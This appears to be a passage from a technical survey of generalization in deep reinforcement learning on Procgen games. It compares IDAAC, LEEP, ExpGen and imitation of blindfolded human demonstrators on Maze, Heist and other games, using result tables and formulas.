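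The dual-agent results cover half the games and are averaged over the whole of training, but are otherwise comparable to those of Xie and colleagues. Hard-mode and easy-mode returns aren't comparable because the levels and the range of possible scores differ.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports returns for all 16 games after 25 million steps on 200 levels. This familiar format can mislead here, because 100 of the levels are easy and 100 are hard, and the returns are for the training levels. They measure how well the agents learned, not how well they generalize.

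*DNA* (2022), another version of PPO with separate networks for the policy and the value function, has a rescaled hard-mode average of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for PPO and 0.75 for PPG. The PPG figure comes from an earlier paper with three seeds. These hard-mode averages cannot be compared with IDAAC's 0.50, which is for easy mode.

Several methods from earlier sections have no scores on the standard suite. IPO has no published Procgen results, and the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties apparently have none either. DARL and the style-based SAR have results only from Lee and colleagues' tests on eight games, and WAPPO has results only for altered versions of the games. Among the methods that penalize a domain, level or progress signal in the features, only IDAAC has a full set of standard scores.

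## Games where invariance does not help: Maze, Heist and test-time uncertainty

IDAAC does far better than PPO in BigFish and Plunder, but it barely improves on PPO in Maze, and in Heist it does no better than a policy that never saw the screen. In both games, the agent sees the entire level from above. In Maze, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, so a return of 5.6 means it reaches the cheese in 56% of levels. In Heist, it gets 10 for reaching the gem, which is behind a series of colored locks.

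### A smaller gap from worse training

The table gives the returns that Raileanu and Fergus report for the two games.

| Method | Maze, training | Maze, unseen | Maze, gap | Heist, training | Heist, unseen | Heist, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| PPG | 9.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| DAAC | 6.6 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

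IDAAC's generalization gap in Maze is 2.8 points smaller than PPO's, but 2.7 of those points come from a lower training return. In Heist, the gap is 3.6 points smaller, and 2.6 of those points come from a lower training return. DAAC, which has no order loss, shows most of the same drop in training return, so the separate networks or their training schedule probably cause most of it.

On unseen Maze levels, IDAAC scores only 0.6 more than a policy trained on blanked-out images, and on unseen Heist levels the two score the same.

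Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Zisselman and colleagues trained IDAAC on Maze for 100 million steps, but its return on unseen levels peaked at around 25 million.

### A maze with invisible walls

Zisselman and colleagues argue that invariance alone can't solve games like Maze. In their thought experiment, the screen shows only the agent's position, not the walls or the cheese. This is close to the least an observation can reveal about the level while the game remains solvable.

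An agent with memory can still work out which training maze it is in by trying to move and remembering whether its position changed. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed or fail, the agent could tell $2^7=128$ mazes apart in seven attempts. It could then follow the route it had memorized for that maze.

A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, trained on 128 hidden mazes that all had the same colors. It solved 85% of the training mazes, but on new mazes it never did better than the random policy it started from.

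An agent can therefore overfit even when no single observation reveals the level. An adversary that examined one frame at a time would remove little level information here, because the agent infers which level it is in from its own movements.

The experiment is weaker evidence about why IDAAC fails in the ordinary game. IDAAC has no memory, so it can't identify a maze by bumping into walls, but in the ordinary game it can identify the maze from the layout visible in a single frame. Hiding the walls also removes information that a good player needs. Taking the shortest path to the cheese is optimal in every level of the ordinary game. This rule ignores colors and textures, so an invariant solution exists. The difficulty is that a network can earn the same training reward by memorizing 200 routes.

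Even when the walls are invisible, an agent can eventually find the cheese in any maze without loops by following one wall. But a memorized route is usually shorter, so it earns a higher discounted return. Training to maximize reward therefore favors memorizing routes over learning this general strategy.

### When the best policy has to explore

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* illustrates the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice on the training zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so reading the map is the optimal policy in all of them. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better policy in a new zoo.

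This example also shows a limit of invariant policy optimization (IPO). Map reading is optimal in every training zoo, so it satisfies IPO's constraint. Looking through the windows generalizes better but does not satisfy the constraint.

The paper formalizes this with Bayesian probability. Let $D$ be what the agent has learned from its training levels, and let $M$ be one possible version of the whole game, including how unseen levels work. The posterior $P(M\mid D)$ gives the probability of each version after training. At the start of a test episode, nature in effect draws one version and doesn't tell the agent which. The agent's expected return is

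$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which the agent can't see the full state. The paper calls this one an epistemic POMDP because the agent lacks knowledge. In Maze, the screen shows every wall, but after training on 200 levels the agent still can't reliably find a route through a new layout. If the prior probabilities are right, the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$ is the best possible policy for new levels.

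Optimal policies for POMDPs generally use memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random. The paper demonstrates this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and a limit of 20 guesses. A deep Q-network trained on 10,000 pictures always gives the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats the mistake until it reaches the limit. Guessing at random after a first mistake and working through the labels by elimination both did better on new pictures. All three strategies did equally well in training.

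Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to a picture being a shirt and 0.2 to it being a coat, and that these probabilities are right.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4.0 |
| Guess "shirt" 80% of the time | 1.0 |
| Guess "shirt" 67% of the time | 0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.2 |

The third policy is the best one that doesn't use memory. It chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the agent's belief that the label is correct.

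The best policy can even consist of actions that aren't optimal in any version of the game. Suppose there are two equally likely versions. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first version and −2 in the second, another gives the reverse, and waiting gives 0 in both. The best policy without memory is to wait, although waiting isn't optimal in either version.

PPO's entropy bonus also makes a policy more random, but it ignores what the agent knows. The paper proves that a policy randomized in this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. A maze agent should move decisively in familiar layouts and explore only in unfamiliar ones.

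### LEEP: four policies that have to agree

Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible versions of Maze, so the same paper approximates it with LEEP. The random sample of training levels that each of LEEP's four policies trains on stands in for one plausible version of the game. The combined policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_j \pi_j(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_j \pi_j(a'\mid s)}$$

and each policy minimizes

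$$L_i=L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

with $\alpha=1$. Suppose all four policies go left at a junction with probability 0.9. The combined policy does the same. If two of them favor left and two favor right, each with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. Disagreement therefore leads to random exploration.

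*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* also tested LEEP on Maze with only 50 training levels. PPO's return on unseen levels fell below the untrained policy's during training, while LEEP's did not. With 200 levels, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and replacing the maximum with an average also lowered LEEP's returns on unseen levels.

### ExpGen: exploring on purpose

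Random moves are a slow way to explore a maze, because an agent that chooses at random at each junction often goes back the way it came. Zisselman and colleagues therefore train a separate policy to explore. Their method, Explore to Generalize or ExpGen, works as follows:

1. Train an exploration policy with memory on the training levels. It ignores the game's reward and instead gets
$$r_t=\log\left\|s_t-s_t^{\text{near}}\right\|$$
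where $s_t$ is the current frame, shrunk to 21×21 pixels, and $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is the second most similar frame from earlier in the same episode. New places look different from old ones, so they earn more.
2. Train ten policies without memory to maximize the game's reward, using ordinary PPO or IDAAC.
3. In a new level, let each of the ten policies choose an action. If enough of them agree, take that action.
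4. If they don't agree, follow the exploration policy for a few steps and then ask the ten again. The number of steps is random, so the agent doesn't get stuck moving back and forth between two squares.

The method depends on the exploration policy working in new levels. Zisselman and colleagues measured the policy's generalization gap as a percentage of its training score. In Maze, the gap was 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for PPO trained on the game's reward. It was 8.5% against 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% against 13.1% in Miner. A later Maze test with three seeds gave a gap of 7.7% for the same exploration reward, so 1.7% may be too low, but 7.7% is still far below PPO's gap. The exploration policy had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja.

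"Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL" suggests that exploration is harder to memorize because it doesn't depend on where the reward is. In Maze, the exploration policy avoids the cheese, because reaching it would end the episode and stop the exploration reward. The agent therefore needs the ten other policies, which are trained on the game's own reward, to agree on the final steps to the cheese.

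An ablation on Maze separates the effect of the ensemble from that of the exploration policy.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random action when it disagrees | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

The ensemble with random actions improves on PPO by 0.6, and replacing the random actions with deliberate exploration adds another 2.0. Memory helps the exploration policy but not the PPO agent, which does slightly better in training and slightly worse on new mazes, consistent with the hidden-maze result.

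A single policy trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards also did better than PPO on unseen mazes, but worse than ExpGen.

### Where ExpGen helps

The table compares returns on unseen levels from the main experiment, in which each method had ten runs.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
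| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ExpGen with PPO raises the success rate in Heist from 24% to 74%. Its generalization gaps, 1.3 in Maze and 2.0 in Heist, are larger than IDAAC's, but its returns on unseen levels are far higher.

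Exploring does little harm in Maze and Heist, where a wrong turn only wastes time. Maze allows 500 steps, and people who can see the whole maze need about 29 to reach the cheese. In BigFish, however, touching a larger fish ends the episode, and ExpGen with PPO scores only a third as much as IDAAC. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration at test time needs safeguards wherever a wrong action can be disastrous.

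Using IDAAC to train the ten policies largely combines the strengths of both methods. The combination scores higher than IDAAC alone in ten games, lower in four and the same in two, but many of the differences are small. In a typical game, a randomly chosen run of the combination beats a randomly chosen run of IDAAC about 60% of the time.

ExpGen also had advantages in these comparisons, since it uses eleven trained networks and the number of policies that must agree is set separately for each game. The threshold is eight out of ten in Heist and six in Maze. In StarPilot, FruitBot, BossFight, CoinRun and Leaper it is one, so any action counts as agreed and the exploration policy has no role. The Maze ablation shows that a larger ensemble alone can't explain the gain in that game.

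No method in this comparison does well in Dodgeball, where the player throws balls at enemies and dies on touching a wall. UCB-DrAC has the highest return on unseen levels, 4.2, but about 19 is attainable. The agents don't master the training levels either, where UCB-DrAC gets 7.3. Doubling the training to 50 million steps raised PPO's return to 8.9 on the training levels but only 3.7 on unseen ones, where ExpGen reached 3.8. Exploration is dangerous in this game. Large gains were later reported for mutual distillation in hard mode, but those scores aren't comparable with these.

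### Exploring during training

An agent can also prepare for new levels by exploring more in training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows this on a 5×5 grid with a goal in one corner. The agent always starts in the same corner during training and in a different one at test time. It stores a separate value for every square and action, so it has no encoder and no features that a penalty could make invariant.

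Two agents explored the grid in different ways. One occasionally moved at random, and the other favored actions it had rarely tried. Both quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the second agent reliably found the best route, but the first often did not because it had hardly visited that part of the grid.

EDE, a method for Procgen, trains several value networks and favors actions on which they disagree. With five seeds, its median and interquartile mean on unseen levels were higher than IDAAC's, and its mean was about the same. EDE builds on Q-learning and has no separate policy, so these results don't come from decoupling a policy from a value function.

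### Demonstrators who can't see the maze

Exploration also generalizes better when people demonstrate it. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate recordings of people playing Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while "blindfolded" players saw only the area around their character and had to search for the goal. Both sets of recordings contained the full image, so the blindfold changed how the players behaved but not what the agent saw.

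Blindfolded players took 51.6 steps per maze on average, compared with 28.6 for the others. The table gives the imitators' returns on unseen mazes over ten seeds and a result from an earlier study that used recordings of a trained PPO agent.

| Demonstrator | Levels | Recordings | Total steps | Return on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 100 | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 ± 0.29 |
| Full view, more recordings | 100 | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 ± 0.30 |
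| Blindfolded | 100 | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 ± 0.47 |
| PPO agent, earlier study | 200 | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 ± 0.16 |

In the second row, each group has 200 levels and 4,000 recordings, so a larger dataset cannot explain the advantage of imitating blindfolded players. In each game, both kinds of imitator came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On unseen levels, imitators of blindfolded players kept improving, while the others got slightly worse.

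Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the imitator falls short of optimal play. The part that depends on new levels grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrated levels and $I$ is the information about the level that the demonstrator uses. Halving $I$ reduces this part as much as doubling $m$, provided that the demonstrator can still solve the task. The blindfold limits the demonstrator's information and does not constrain the imitator's encoder, as an adversarial penalty would.

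Hiding the maze had the opposite effect on the recurrent agent, which memorized its 128 hidden mazes. A likely reason is that the agent played the same mazes repeatedly for reward, while the human players recorded only 20 games per level and had to rely on searching.

The best way to limit what demonstrators see depends on the task. In a second experiment, people guided a robot arm to insert pegs into holes. After training on two shapes, policies that imitated demonstrators who could see the hole succeeded with two new shapes 20% and 17% of the time. Masking the hole from the demonstrators raised these rates to 100% and 96%. Adding moderate random noise to the image raised them to 96% and 79%, but heavy noise reduced them to 21% and 54% because the demonstrators themselves often failed.

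### Appearance, length and layout

Based on these results, the games could be sorted by what an agent can memorize about a level. The table includes only games with fairly clear evidence for one group.

| What is specific to the level | Games | What the agent should learn to do | Where the gains have come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | BigFish, Plunder | React to nearby objects, whatever their colors | DAAC and IDAAC |
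| Length | Climber, CaveFlyer, Ninja | Keep heading for a goal that is off screen | IDAAC in Climber, PPG in CaveFlyer |
| Layout | Maze, Heist | Plan a route, or search for one | ExpGen, blindfolded demonstrators |

Removing level information should do the least harm in the appearance group, because a fish's color doesn't affect whether it is safe to eat. IDAAC's largest gains are in this group, but most of them also appear on the training levels, so they don't prove that the agent has learned to ignore colors.

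Decoupling should help most in the length group, but the evidence is mixed. IDAAC is well ahead of PPO in Climber, slightly ahead in Ninja, and not ahead in CaveFlyer.

In the layout group, the agent needs the level-specific information to act. A penalty strong enough to hide which maze the agent is in would also hide where the walls are. The hidden-maze experiment supports treating this group separately, because the agent overfitted completely even though all the mazes had the same colors.

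Jumper belongs to both of the last two groups because its levels differ in length and the agent has to find its way around obstacles. IDAAC and ExpGen each improve on PPO by less than a point in this game. Dodgeball doesn't fit any group well, since agents have trouble learning even its training levels.
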